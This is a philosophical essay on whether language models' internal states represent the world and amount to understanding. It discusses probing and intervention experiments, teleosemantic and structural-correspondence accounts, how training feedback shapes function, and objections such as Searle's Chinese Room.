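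The activations *h* carry information about *Z* if knowing them reduces uncertainty about *Z*. The size of the reduction is the mutual information, *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*), where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Researchers cannot measure the remaining uncertainty directly, but it is at most a probe's expected loss, the usual measure of the probe's error. Suppose half the chests in a set of stories are empty, which makes the initial uncertainty one bit. If a probe has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a chest is empty. A successful probe is therefore enough to show that the activations meet the information condition.

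To test whether a model uses the information, researchers remove it and check whether the output gets worse. But nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so nobody knows exactly what to remove. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. In the later version of her paper, she suggests considering only probes that are accurate, linear and no larger than necessary. An intervention removes the information only if it makes every such probe less certain about *Z*.

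The intervention must also leave other information unchanged. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", and researchers suspect this is because it tracks whether each noun is singular or plural. They remove that information, and the difference in probability disappears. But it may have disappeared because they also damaged the model's information about which words depend on which. Harding therefore requires that probes for all other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. She acknowledges that real experiments can only approximate this.

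By this standard, the Othello experiments are better evidence of use than the beaker experiment. Nanda and colleagues moved the activations along a single direction that a probe had identified, whereas Li and colleagues replaced all the activations for a beaker's description, which may also have carried other information.

### Finding an error inside the model

The capacity for error is harder to define. Suppose flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes cause it too. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents flies-or-bees, and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation must deal with it.

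*Teleosemantic* theories deal with this problem by appealing to function. The frog's state represents flies, even when a bee sets it off, because its function is to detect flies. These theories usually derive the function from history. For example, natural selection may have preserved the mechanism because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies. Language models did not evolve, but a history of learning might also give their internal states functions.

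Once a theory specifies what would make an internal state correct, researchers can test whether an incorrect state caused a particular mistake. Millière and Buckner explain the test with grammatical number. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject but the model predicts a plural verb. If a probe reads "plural" from the model's activations, the researchers shift the activations until it reads "singular", while leaving other information intact. If the model then predicts a singular verb, they have evidence that it had misrepresented the subject and that this caused the mistake, though later findings could still overturn that evidence.

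Under Harding's test, a state misrepresents a property if correcting the state improves the output. In one of her examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the state to represent "waltzes" as a noun should lead the model to classify the sentence as grammatical.

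Researchers could run the same test on stories about chests. If a model writes that the key is still in the chest after the player has taken it, they would check whether the model's activations also place the key there. If so, they would correct the activations and see whether the model then gives the right answer. Li and colleagues call the source of their models' errors a "key question" but leave it open.

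Sometimes the probe reads the true value but the output is wrong. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how different fields use the idea of representation, calls this "misuse". Someone wearing prism glasses may reach for a cup and miss it, even though their visual system still has usable information about where it is. Something similar may have happened in the chess networks Balogh and Jelasity studied. Most of the illegal moves they examined were illegal even on the board the probe read, so a mistaken board could not explain them.

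To tell whether a model is misusing a state or the state misrepresents the world, we need to know what the state represents. Suppose the removal tag that Tang and colleagues found is on an object that is still in one of the boxes. If the tag represents that the object is in no box, it is false. If it represents only that someone took the object out of some box, it may be true, in which case the later layers are misusing it. Cancelling the tag could correct the model's answer in both cases, so a corrected answer would not show what the tag represents. This fits a point that Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher David Chalmers, that a theory of content has to allow for error but that the possibility of error does not determine what a state is about.

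Some writers would drop the error condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success in a particular task, so misrepresentation alone does not explain failure and need not be a test for representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model has something like beliefs, finds the condition redundant for its purposes. Dropping it is reasonable if the aim is only to detect representations. But errors matter a great deal for deciding whether a state is about words or about cities, because a state about words would be wrong on different occasions from a state about cities.

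### Colours or colour words?

A state could pass all of Harding's tests and still represent only text. Her examples can all be read as properties of language, such as whether a word is a noun. She also avoids the question of whether models represent the world by stipulating the model's task instead of looking for one that involves the world.

Williams takes up that question with a different kind of evidence. A *structural correspondence* is a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in some domain. In the best-known example, each "place cell" in a rat's hippocampus is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these relations among the cells to find the shortest way to a goal.

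Structural correspondences are easy to find, so Williams, like most defenders of this approach, counts only those that the system *exploits*. A system exploits a correspondence when its processing is sensitive to the correspondence and the correspondence explains the system's success at a task.

Abdou and colleagues found that language models give similar activations to the words for similar colours. This may be because the models represent how colours are related. But people also use "orange" and "red" in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words mirror the relations among colours to some degree. If a model used only the match between its activations and those statistics, its activations would still match the relations among colours as a by-product.

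This rival explanation is hard to dismiss because simple word counts predicted the colours almost as well as BERT's activations did. BERT may still rely on more than these statistics, but the colour match gives little reason to think so.

### Sensitivity to relations

Williams breaks exploitation into two requirements, causal sensitivity and success relevance. A system is *causally sensitive* to an internal relation if the relation affects the system's later processing. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to mirror some relation among things in a person's surroundings. The shades would not represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.

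Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) as evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. They gave models a prompt that stated the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector to their activations. Without this vector, they would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw".

The researchers then took the vector from the Polish example and added it while the model was processing other prompts. When the model was about to name a country, the vector pushed it towards that country's capital, from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often the capital rose in the model's ranking of possible answers without becoming its answer. In 37% of cases the intervention had no effect. It failed less often with some other relations, such as that between a verb and its past tense.

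Williams links this result to structural correspondence by speculating that the model computes the offset between its points for "France" and "Paris" and applies the same offset to "Poland". If so, its processing is sensitive to a relation between vectors. Merullo and colleagues showed that adding the vector has an effect, but Williams leaves whether and how models compute such offsets to future research. Even if a model does use the offset between a country and its capital, it might ignore other relations, such as the distance between its points for two colours.

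### If Poland moved its capital

The remaining requirement is *success relevance*, which a correspondence has only if the system does better at its task because the match is close. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to those internal distances, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

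This requirement means we have to say what a language model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, and for a while most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the most probable next word, because what people write has hardly changed.

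The output and the activations are the same under both descriptions, so researchers cannot choose between them by looking inside the model. Williams, following Shea, proposes choosing by the behaviour's history. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish or maintain the behaviour. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually nutritious. A frog that catches a pellet has therefore failed, even though the pellet was small, black and flying. According to Shea, natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributions to an individual's survival can all determine what counts as success.

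The corresponding process for a language model is training. True sentences are often probable, but when a falsehood is more probable, pretraining favours the falsehood. Williams concludes that the task of a purely pretrained model is to produce probable text.

He reaches a different conclusion about models trained on human feedback. Developers use reviewers' preferences between answers to train another network, the reward model, which scores the language model's responses during further training. If reviewers mark answers down because they are false, then whether an answer is true helps determine which of the model's habits survive training. The model can then acquire the task of giving true answers, and it would fail at that task if it still answered "Warsaw" after the capital had moved.

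The task alone does not determine whether a model uses a correspondence with the world or only with text. A purely pretrained model might represent actual capitals as a step towards predicting text. Williams imagines a prompt that calls for an answer in the voice of someone bad at geography. The model might start from the correct capital and adjust its answer to produce a likely mistake. Or it might rely only on which city names tend to appear with which country names.

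An experiment could decide between these possibilities in cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital. Researchers could adjust the activations to match the actual capitals more closely, separately adjust them to match the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves performance more. Performance would mean predicting text for a purely pretrained model, and giving true answers for a model whose training rewarded truth.

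A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to this. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models' activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probes associated with a city's true location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

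Williams thinks that because both models were only pretrained, the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they named the right country. He also points out that the researchers did not test whether the models' internal states correspond to word statistics instead. The experiment shows that something along the probes' directions affects the answers, but that something could be a record of which place names occur together.

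Williams concludes that learning only from text does not in principle prevent a model from representing the world. Whether any model does so, and which parts of the world it represents, remain empirical questions. To answer them, researchers will need to find out which internal relations a model responds to and compare how rival correspondences affect its success.

### What feedback selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that some models already have internal states that represent the world. For a state to do so, they say, it must have a suitable causal and informational relation to things in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying information about those things.

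They rely on the training text for the relation to the world. People wrote much of it in response to real cities, animals and events, so those things have indirectly affected the model. Williams sees a difficulty for such proposals. People often write about things that are absent, long past, possible or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. This is a serious problem if the information has to be about the writer's immediate surroundings, but less so for lasting facts that many independent texts repeat, such as which city is a country's capital.

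In the 2025 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two ways a state could acquire its function, one of which is training on human preferences. If people reward factual accuracy, training favours internal states that help the model produce accurate answers, and those states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. Whether a state represents the world depends on what training selected it to do, so cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient.

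The other way, which they limit to certain domains, needs only pretraining. Texts often record people doing tasks that have their own standards of success, and predicting such a text may require doing the task. Board games are the clearest case. Othello-GPT learned from transcripts of random legal games, so the board alone determined which moves could come next. A network that tracks the board also tracks the statistics of the transcripts, and the two never diverge as they do in the case of Kraków and Warsaw. Othello is therefore a good case for representation but a poor guide to whether a model represents cities.

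The argument from preferences also has a gap, because reviewers reward what they believe to be true. If they have not heard about Kraków, they will approve of "Warsaw", and a reward model trained on their judgements will score it highly. A state that tracked reviewers' beliefs would therefore earn as much reward as one that tracked the facts, and sometimes more. Defenders can reply that reviewers usually believe Warsaw is the capital because it is, so the fact still helps to explain the reward. But people also usually write "Warsaw" because it is the capital, and Williams does not think this gives a pretrained model the task of telling the truth. Defenders need another difference between preference training and pretraining. The best candidate is that reviewers are supposed to penalise answers they discover to be false, while next-token prediction never penalises a probable falsehood for being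 false.

The argument from preferences also applies to only some of the models in the experiments. The colour results came from BERT and similar models, and the clearest board results came from Othello-GPT, none of which was trained on people's judgements of truth. Even for a chatbot, reviewers see answers about only a small fraction of what the model learned in pretraining. If none of the answers they judged depended on the location of a certain bridge in New York, it is unclear whether feedback gave the model's state for that bridge a new function.

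### Answers that a program can check

Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. For a math problem, the program might compare the model's answer with a stored solution or verify a proof line by line. For a coding problem, it might run the model's code on a set of tests. Millière and Buckner describe a stage of posttraining that teaches models to write a "chain of thought" before they answer, and developers often use automatic checks at this stage.

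With these checks, the reward no longer depends on what a reviewer believes. A faulty proof might persuade a reader, but a reliable proof checker will reject it, so it gets no reward. In mathematics and programming, correctness can therefore shape a model more directly than it does through human preferences. This strengthens the case that some internal states have the function of tracking what is correct.

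Training a model on the results of running its code also weakens Bender and Koller's comparison with a model that has seen Java code but never a program running. When a developer runs the model's code and rewards the versions that pass tests, the code's behavior helps determine the model's weights. This supplies some of what Bender and Koller said the training data lacked.

The benefit does not extend easily to cities. To check an answer about Poland, the program would probably consult a stored list of capitals. If the list still gives "Warsaw" after the capital has moved to Kraków, the program will keep rewarding the wrong answer until somebody updates the list. The model's function might then be to match the list. Code tests have a similar weakness, since code can pass an incomplete set of tests without doing what the user wanted. The more closely an automatic check follows the facts, the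 more it brings the world into training.

Tools may connect a model to the world more directly. In a 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models are increasingly part of systems that use tools. If a model is rewarded for actually booking a train seat, its success depends on the railway's booking system and not only on whether its report sounds right. Such a model falls outside the text-only case that Williams set out to examine.

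Rewarding a model for its final answer also does not give every step toward that answer the function of being true. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct. Some models even performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. Automatic checks therefore support claims about the states that produce correct answers more strongly than claims about what the model writes along the way.

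### Identical models with different histories

Better feedback does not answer a more basic objection. Anders Søgaard raises the case of identical models with different histories. Suppose one network gets its weights partly from feedback about truth, and another reaches exactly the same weights, by coincidence, through next-token prediction alone. If history determines content, a state in the first network might represent Poland while its exact counterpart in the second represents only patterns in the use of the word "Poland". This is hard to accept for anyone who wants representations to explain what a network does, since both networks compute the same answers in the same way.

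Teleosemantic theories of animal minds face a similar objection. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of him. The copy has no evolutionary or personal history, so a strictly historical theory implies that its brain states would represent nothing, even though it would talk and act just as he did.

Those who think content depends on a network's history can accept that identical networks may differ in content. On their view, content also explains why a network came to work as it does and what counts as a failure. After the move to Kraków, both networks answer "Warsaw", but only the one whose training rewarded truth has failed at its task. If they are right, no experiment on the inside of a network could show by itself that its states represent the world, because probes and interventions would give the same results on both networks.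 Researchers would also need to know how the network was trained.

Another response makes what a state represents depend on the system's future instead of its past. Millière and Buckner mention Buckner's earlier proposal that a state represents whatever it tends to become a better indicator of as the system corrects its own errors. Identical networks that correct their errors in the same way would then have the same content, whatever their pasts. But it is unclear how this proposal would apply to a chatbot whose weights no longer change.

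Training history also probably doesn't give an artefact a single set of functions. Harding notes that pretraining and later training have different objectives, and that models can learn a new task from examples in a prompt without changing their weights. She adds that selection also works on whole models, because the less successful ones soon fall out of use. Pretraining might favour a state because it helps predict text, later feedback might preserve it because it helps the model give true answers, and the model might stay in use because customers enjoy talking to it.

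Designers' intentions could determine what a system's function is, as they seem to for many tools. A thermometer is for measuring temperature because somebody made it for that purpose. Millière and Buckner allow that some artificial systems may get their functions this way. But relying on designers' intentions would be awkward for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who want to show that a model's states have meaning independently of how people interpret them.

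In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant instead concludes that language models represent a class of "appropriate" text constructed by their makers, and do not directly represent the world. He treats a language model as something people use to learn about something else, like a map. Norms of appropriate use determine what a map represents, so a map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a lost tourist tries to use it in Brussels. The makers of language models construct the class of appropriate text by filtering the training text and then tuning the models towards acceptable answers. Ruyant's claim is about the model as a whole, so it does not rule out internal states that track cities or chests. But it offers another account of what feedback achieves, in which meeting reviewers' demands for accuracy is part of what makes a text appropriate.

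Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution. He argues that only organisms achieve grounding, through encounters with a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but cannot create it. If he is right, no amount of feedback on text would ground a model. But he also thinks that simple organisms connect with their surroundings without any representational content. A model could therefore have states that meet the conditions on information, use and error and still lack what he calls grounding.

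## Does tracking a situation amount to understanding it?

Suppose a model passes every test for representing the chest as empty. Whether it also understands the situation depends on what understanding requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three views of understanding language

*Internalists* think that understanding language means responding to words with the right internal structures, such as concepts. A reader understands "You pick up the key" if the sentence changes the reader's representation of the room in the right way. *Referentialists* think that understanding a sentence means being in a position to know what it would take for the sentence to be true. Someone who understands "The chest is empty" can look into a room and tell whether the sentence is true there. *Pragmatists* think that understanding means using language in the right way, for example by drawing sensible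 inferences and giving suitable replies, and they do not require any particular internal structure.

For an internalist, world-model findings are direct evidence about understanding, because they concern the internal states that a text produces in a model. An internalist still has to say whether these states are the right structures for understanding.

Li and colleagues' results partly support the referentialist. Their probes recovered which propositions about a scene were true, false or unknown, and this is close to knowing which situations would make a sentence true. But a model that takes only text can't observe a situation directly, so it can compare a sentence only with a situation that other sentences describe.

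For a pragmatist, a model that always says the right things about the chest understands the story, whatever happens inside it. Internal evidence can still help, because nobody can test every possible reply. Tang and colleagues, for example, used the removal tag they found inside their models to predict mistakes in the models' answers.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024), which takes the pragmatist side, argues that internalism and referentialism are too ill-defined to apply rigorously in any setting. This is a fair complaint about the phrase "the right internal structures". But any test of behaviour covers a limited number of cases, and a crude system may happen to do well on them.

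There may also be several kinds of understanding. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) distinguishes structural understanding, which lets someone produce coherent language, from referential understanding, which lets them identify the things and situations described. It adds social understanding, which concerns other people's intentions, and possibly performative understanding, the ability to try the action mentioned. A player who reads "There is a key in the chest" might continue the story sensibly, picture the chest, realise that the game's author is giving a hint, or go and get the key. The chest experiments mostly concern structural and referential understanding.

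### Grades of understanding

Other accounts treat understanding as a matter of degree, which suits models that do some things well and others badly. The least demanding account starts from a definition by the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). They define world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of entities, relations and processes in the real world. This means that the structure of a world model matches the structure of what it represents, and that the system's behaviour depends on this match.

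The definition mentions the real world, so strictly it excludes a model of an invented chest. Millière and Buckner use a looser definition that covers whatever environment a system has, and Mitchell allows for models of imaginary worlds. By this looser standard, a language model has a small world model of the room if its states for "the key is in the chest" and "the player has the key" differ in the right way and its replies depend on that difference. Li and colleagues' intervention comes close to showing this for the beakers.

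But a lift controller also meets this definition. Its states mirror the order of the floors, and the lift's movements depend on those states. Few people would say the controller understands the building, so a world model in this sense is at best one part of understanding.

Freeborn (2026) asks for more in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. On his account, a system understands some property of a target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, is connected to the target by stable principles, and supports reliable predictions. He borrows a test for real regularities from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A pattern in some data is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance.

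By this standard, a network that stored every story with its ending would understand nothing, because it would have compressed nothing. A network would understand a little if it instead applied the rule "what you take out is no longer inside" to any object and any container. Freeborn suspects that deep learning systems usually have a "fractured understanding", made up of many pieces that each work in a limited area.

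He does not apply the account to language models, because he thinks people often confuse two questions about them. One is whether a model understands human language, and the other is whether this gives it an understanding of the world. In a text adventure, a rule about where objects go is also a rule about which sentences can come next, so a model's success with the chest does not distinguish understanding the language from understanding the world.

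### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three levels of understanding and match each to something researchers have found inside networks. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected.

At the lowest level, *conceptual understanding*, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. The main example is a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers held the direction's activity at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. In the chest example, conceptual understanding would need something inside the model that responds similarly to "the chest", "the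 old trunk" and "the box you just opened".

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts. It is static if the facts stay fixed after training, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist, and dynamic if the model updates them as things change. Beckmann and Queloz's dynamic example is Othello-GPT, whose internal board changes with each move. The emptied chest is also a dynamic case, but the later experiments on boxes complicate it, because Tang and colleagues' models seemed to gather the changes only when they had to answer.

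If dynamic understanding requires a record that changes as the story does, these models lack it even when they answer correctly. That requirement may be too strict, since people do not always keep such records either. Someone who hears that Anna's brother sold the piano may not think about the letter inside it until somebody asks where the letter is.

The highest level, *principled understanding*, means grasping a rule that connects many facts. Here Beckmann and Queloz rely on an experiment led by Neel Nanda, in which a small network learned to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100%.

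The researchers worked out how it did this. The network turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number, and adds two numbers by combining their angles:

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network doesn't need a separate step to compute the remainder. With *k* = 1, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score almost as high as 13. With a larger *k*, the score drops faster on either side of 13 but peaks again at other answers. The network adds up the scores for five values of *k*, and only the right answer scores high for all five.

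In the chest example, principled understanding would require a general rule for what happens when somebody removes an object. Oh and Demberg found attention heads that select a position in the text regardless of which object is named there, so part of the procedure is general. But Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar circuit that completes any repeated pattern, such as predicting "Jordan" when "Michael" appears again after "Michael Jordan". They do not count this as principled understanding because the circuit does not connect facts. By that standard, the box circuit probably doesn't qualify either.

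Whether the addition network understands addition is also debatable. A pocket calculator applies a general rule too, and hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network found its rule by compressing examples, while engineers built the calculator's rule in. That difference is real, but it concerns where the rules came from, and once training is over both the network and the calculator just apply them. "Principled understanding" may therefore be too generous a term for general and efficient computation.

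Beckmann and Queloz warn that larger models are a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel. For example, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining a mechanism that estimates the sum at roughly 92 with others that work out its final digits. Other researchers found a circuit that correctly handles an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's subject matter can override it, making models less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Millière and Buckner point out that people have a similar bias.

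This mixture gives some support to Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who argued in 2023 that language models might have a different kind of understanding from people. In their view, human understanding depends on concepts and compact causal models, while language models draw on statistical patterns in enormous amounts of text. The bridge and the addition network show that neural networks can also form something like concepts and compact rules. But these exist alongside memorised answers and rough shortcuts, so we can't tell from a correct answer about the chest which of them produced it.

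### Coherence

One stronger requirement is that a model's representations fit together. Millière and Buckner describe a globally coherent world model as one that respects the constraints and equivalences of its whole domain. In the chest story, the key can't be in the chest and the player's pocket at once. If two sequences of actions lead to the same arrangement of objects, the model should expect the same things to be possible after both.

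Millière and Buckner doubt that Othello-GPT meets this demand, because it uses many local rules, though Vafa and colleagues' tests showed that such rules can together produce coherent play. Researchers can test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another by studying its behaviour, but they have to examine its internal workings to find out whether one procedure or hundreds produced those answers.

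The two kinds of evidence can also support different conclusions. Beckmann and Queloz discuss maps of which squares mattered most to Othello-GPT's choice of move. In the version trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal mattered most. In the version trained on championship games, distant squares mattered too, which Beckmann and Queloz treat as a sign that the network grasps the board as a system. Yet a network trained on championship games failed badly when Vafa and colleagues tested it, so sensitivity to the whole board does not guarantee a coherent idea of which moves are legal.

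Most of these failures come from older language models. GPT-4 gave the inconsistent answers to seating puzzles in 2024, and open models from 2024 or earlier made the mistakes that Tang and colleagues traced to a global removal tag. Neither result shows how consistent the leading models of late 2026 are on the same tasks. Rezaee and colleagues had already found clear improvement from one generation to the next, so the old errors may not be permanent.

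Perfect coherence would be a harsh requirement for understanding, since readers of long novels forget who is in the room and most people hold some conflicting beliefs. A more reasonable requirement is that a model's answers about a short story agree with each other. Researchers can check this by asking about the same scene in several ways.

### Planning and imagining

A second demand is that the model can use its picture of a situation to predict what would happen in situations that have not arisen. Mitchell describes how Jacob Andreas, who also worked on the beaker experiments, ranks models on a scale by the questions they can help answer. Andreas takes his examples from the solar system. The last column of the table applies his scale to the chest.

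| Kind of model | Solar system | A question about the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | A fixed list of stored answers | What was in the chest in this exact story? |
| Map | A chart of the planets | Which room is the chest in? |
| Orrery | A clockwork model with moving planets | What is in the chest after the player takes the key? |
| Simulator | A program that calculates gravity | Could the player still get out if the key had snapped in the lock? |

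Mitchell compares the arrangement of place names inside language models to a map, and the models' ability to follow who is doing what in a story to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. An orrery shows where the planets will be tomorrow, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. In 2025 she knew of little evidence that language models contained anything like a detailed causal simulator.

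Millière and Buckner make a similar point about Othello-GPT. The model uses its internal representation of the board to predict the next move, but there is no evidence that it plans several moves ahead to win. This is unsurprising, because it was trained to predict the next move in a transcript, not to win. We can infer little from its lack of planning about models that are rewarded in training for finishing long tasks.

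The interventions described earlier show that the network can continue correctly from a board that no game produced. They do not show that it can imagine such a board, because the researchers supplied it. To imagine alternatives, a system also has to produce the changed state itself and keep it separate from what has actually happened.

Behaviour gives more support. Current chatbots can answer questions about what would have happened if the player had left the key behind, and systems built on language models plan and carry out long programming tasks. But stories and manuals contain a lot of such reasoning, so a model might answer a familiar question without simulating anything. Unfamiliar rules make a better test. For example, a story could say that every object in the chest doubles in weight each time somebody opens the lid, and the researchers could ask when the player will no longer be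 able to lift the key.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Millière and Buckner note that this lets them solve problems that require sequential steps and that a single pass through the network could not handle. A model can then track an imagined scene in its own text, as a person might on paper. But the written steps do not always determine the answer, as the evidence on invalid reasoning showed. Researchers can test this by changing one step, such as where the key is, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

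There is also some internal evidence of planning. Beckmann and Queloz report that Anthropic's researchers traced circuits with which a Claude model plans the structure of a poem. This shows that a model can prepare words it has not yet written, but not that it works out the consequences of an action in a described world. The behavioural evidence for that ability is currently stronger than the internal evidence.

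### Knowing why

Even a perfect simulation might leave out why things happen. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) takes an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row at the start and tips the first. Loops of dominoes then check for divisors. If any loop finds one, a certain stretch of dominoes falls.

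That stretch stays standing because 641 is prime, a fact that no list of standing and fallen dominoes contains. A system that tracks every domino can also explain the stretch by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes did not fall either, and can trace this back as far as anyone likes, but that explanation is worse.

Gupta and Pruthi make the same point about mathematical proofs. They cite Henri Poincaré's observation that most people, after checking each step of a proof, still want to know why the steps come in that order. One of their examples is Don Zagier's proof that every prime with a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For such a prime *p*, the proof considers all triples (*x*, *y*, *z*) of positive whole numbers with *x*² + 4*yz* = *p*. When *p* is 13, these are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1).

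Zagier gives a rule that pairs up the triples and always leaves exactly one without a partner, so their number is odd. Swapping *y* and *z* also pairs up the triples, and because their number is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged. In that triple *y* equals *z*, so *p* = *x*² + (2*y*)². For 13, the unchanged triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 9 + 4. A reader can check every step and still not know how anyone thought of the first rule.

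The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the chest. A model may track the key's move from the chest to the player without connecting it to the locked door upstairs, and so fail to represent why the player wanted the key.

Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a world model could include richer states, such as "641 is prime" or "the player wants to get out". They answer that if states can contain anything, the theory can explain any success after the fact, but only by building the understanding into the states. This is a good objection to the general claim that understanding consists in having a world model. It has less force against a claim about a particular network, because probes and interventions could show whether that network has a state for primality and whether its answers depend on that state.

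They also say they are not arguing that AI models cannot understand. A model can show many of the listed abilities in its answers, such as picking out the key step of a proof, explaining why a step is natural, and giving an outline. A current chatbot will do all of this for Zagier's proof, but mathematicians have discussed that proof at length in public, so the model may be repeating them. A new proof would be a fairer test. In the chest example, researchers could check whether the model's explanation of why the player took the key depends on its internal state for the locked door.

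### The Chinese Room

According to the objections so far, language models need more or better world models to understand. John Searle meant his Chinese Room argument, published in 1980, to show that no program could be enough. He was responding to claims about programs that answered questions about stories. In his example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although this isn't stated in the story. A program could give the same answer from stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

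Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which are based only on the characters' shapes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running a program does no more than he does, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

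World-model findings do not refute Searle's Chinese room argument. Suppose the rules he follows in the room require him to keep a notebook whose symbols accurately track what is in a chest. A researcher could decode the notebook and change an entry to alter Searle's next answer. Searle would still not know that any of it was about a chest. The programs he was criticizing already used stored representations of situations, so his argument allows for such representations in language models.

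The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, with its rules and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his brain would be running a second process that he cannot consult, and that this process might understand Chinese even though he does not.

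The two sides disagree about whether understanding depends only on how a system is organised. If it does, the whole system could understand even though the man in the room doesn't, just as a brain understands English even though no single neuron does. Searle thought understanding also depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. Probes and interventions reveal organisation, so their results can help someone who already accepts that only organisation matters, but they can't persuade someone who doesn't. The results do count against the weaker claim that a language model contains only a record of which words follow which.

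### A representation without a practice

A different argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that understanding is a standing people have within shared practices, not an inner state. In these practices, others can challenge what they say, ask for reasons and hold them responsible. Someone who says that the chest is empty is committed to that claim, and has to explain it or back down if somebody finds a coin inside.

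According to Fenoglio, a language model makes no such commitments. People decide whether its output is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it. He calls a world model "a representation without a practice" and says that enriching the representation never brings it closer to meaning. He compares the hope that it will to Wittgenstein's early theory that sentences picture facts, which Wittgenstein later rejected as a general account of language.

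Fenoglio says the mistake is conceptual, and he does not dispute any measurement. He argues that no behavioural evidence could meet his criterion, because it concerns a system's position in a practice rather than its abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. His argument also treats internal evidence as irrelevant, so neither a better probe nor a failed experiment would strengthen or weaken it.

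Someone could accept all this about commitments and still think that a model understands the situation with the chest. A dog that watches its owner put a biscuit in a box and then take it out again may stop looking in the box. It seems to grasp what has happened, though it has never committed itself to a claim about the box and nobody expects it to give reasons. Fenoglio could reply that the dog, unlike the model, has a body and wants the biscuit, but that would change his argument, because he explicitly says that models lack the right normative standing, not that their problem is lacking a body.

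His view is more convincing about assertion. If a chatbot's reply wrongly says that the chest is empty, the player can't hold the chatbot to account as they would a friend. That matters for trust and responsibility, but whether the model tracks the chest's contents is a separate question.

### How strong the support is

The findings support a limited version of the situation claim well. For short texts about a few objects, several models carry information about what has changed, and researchers have shown that some of these models' answers depend on it. Anyone who counts this as a small degree of understanding can say that those models understand simple situations, though with errors and sometimes only when they have to answer.

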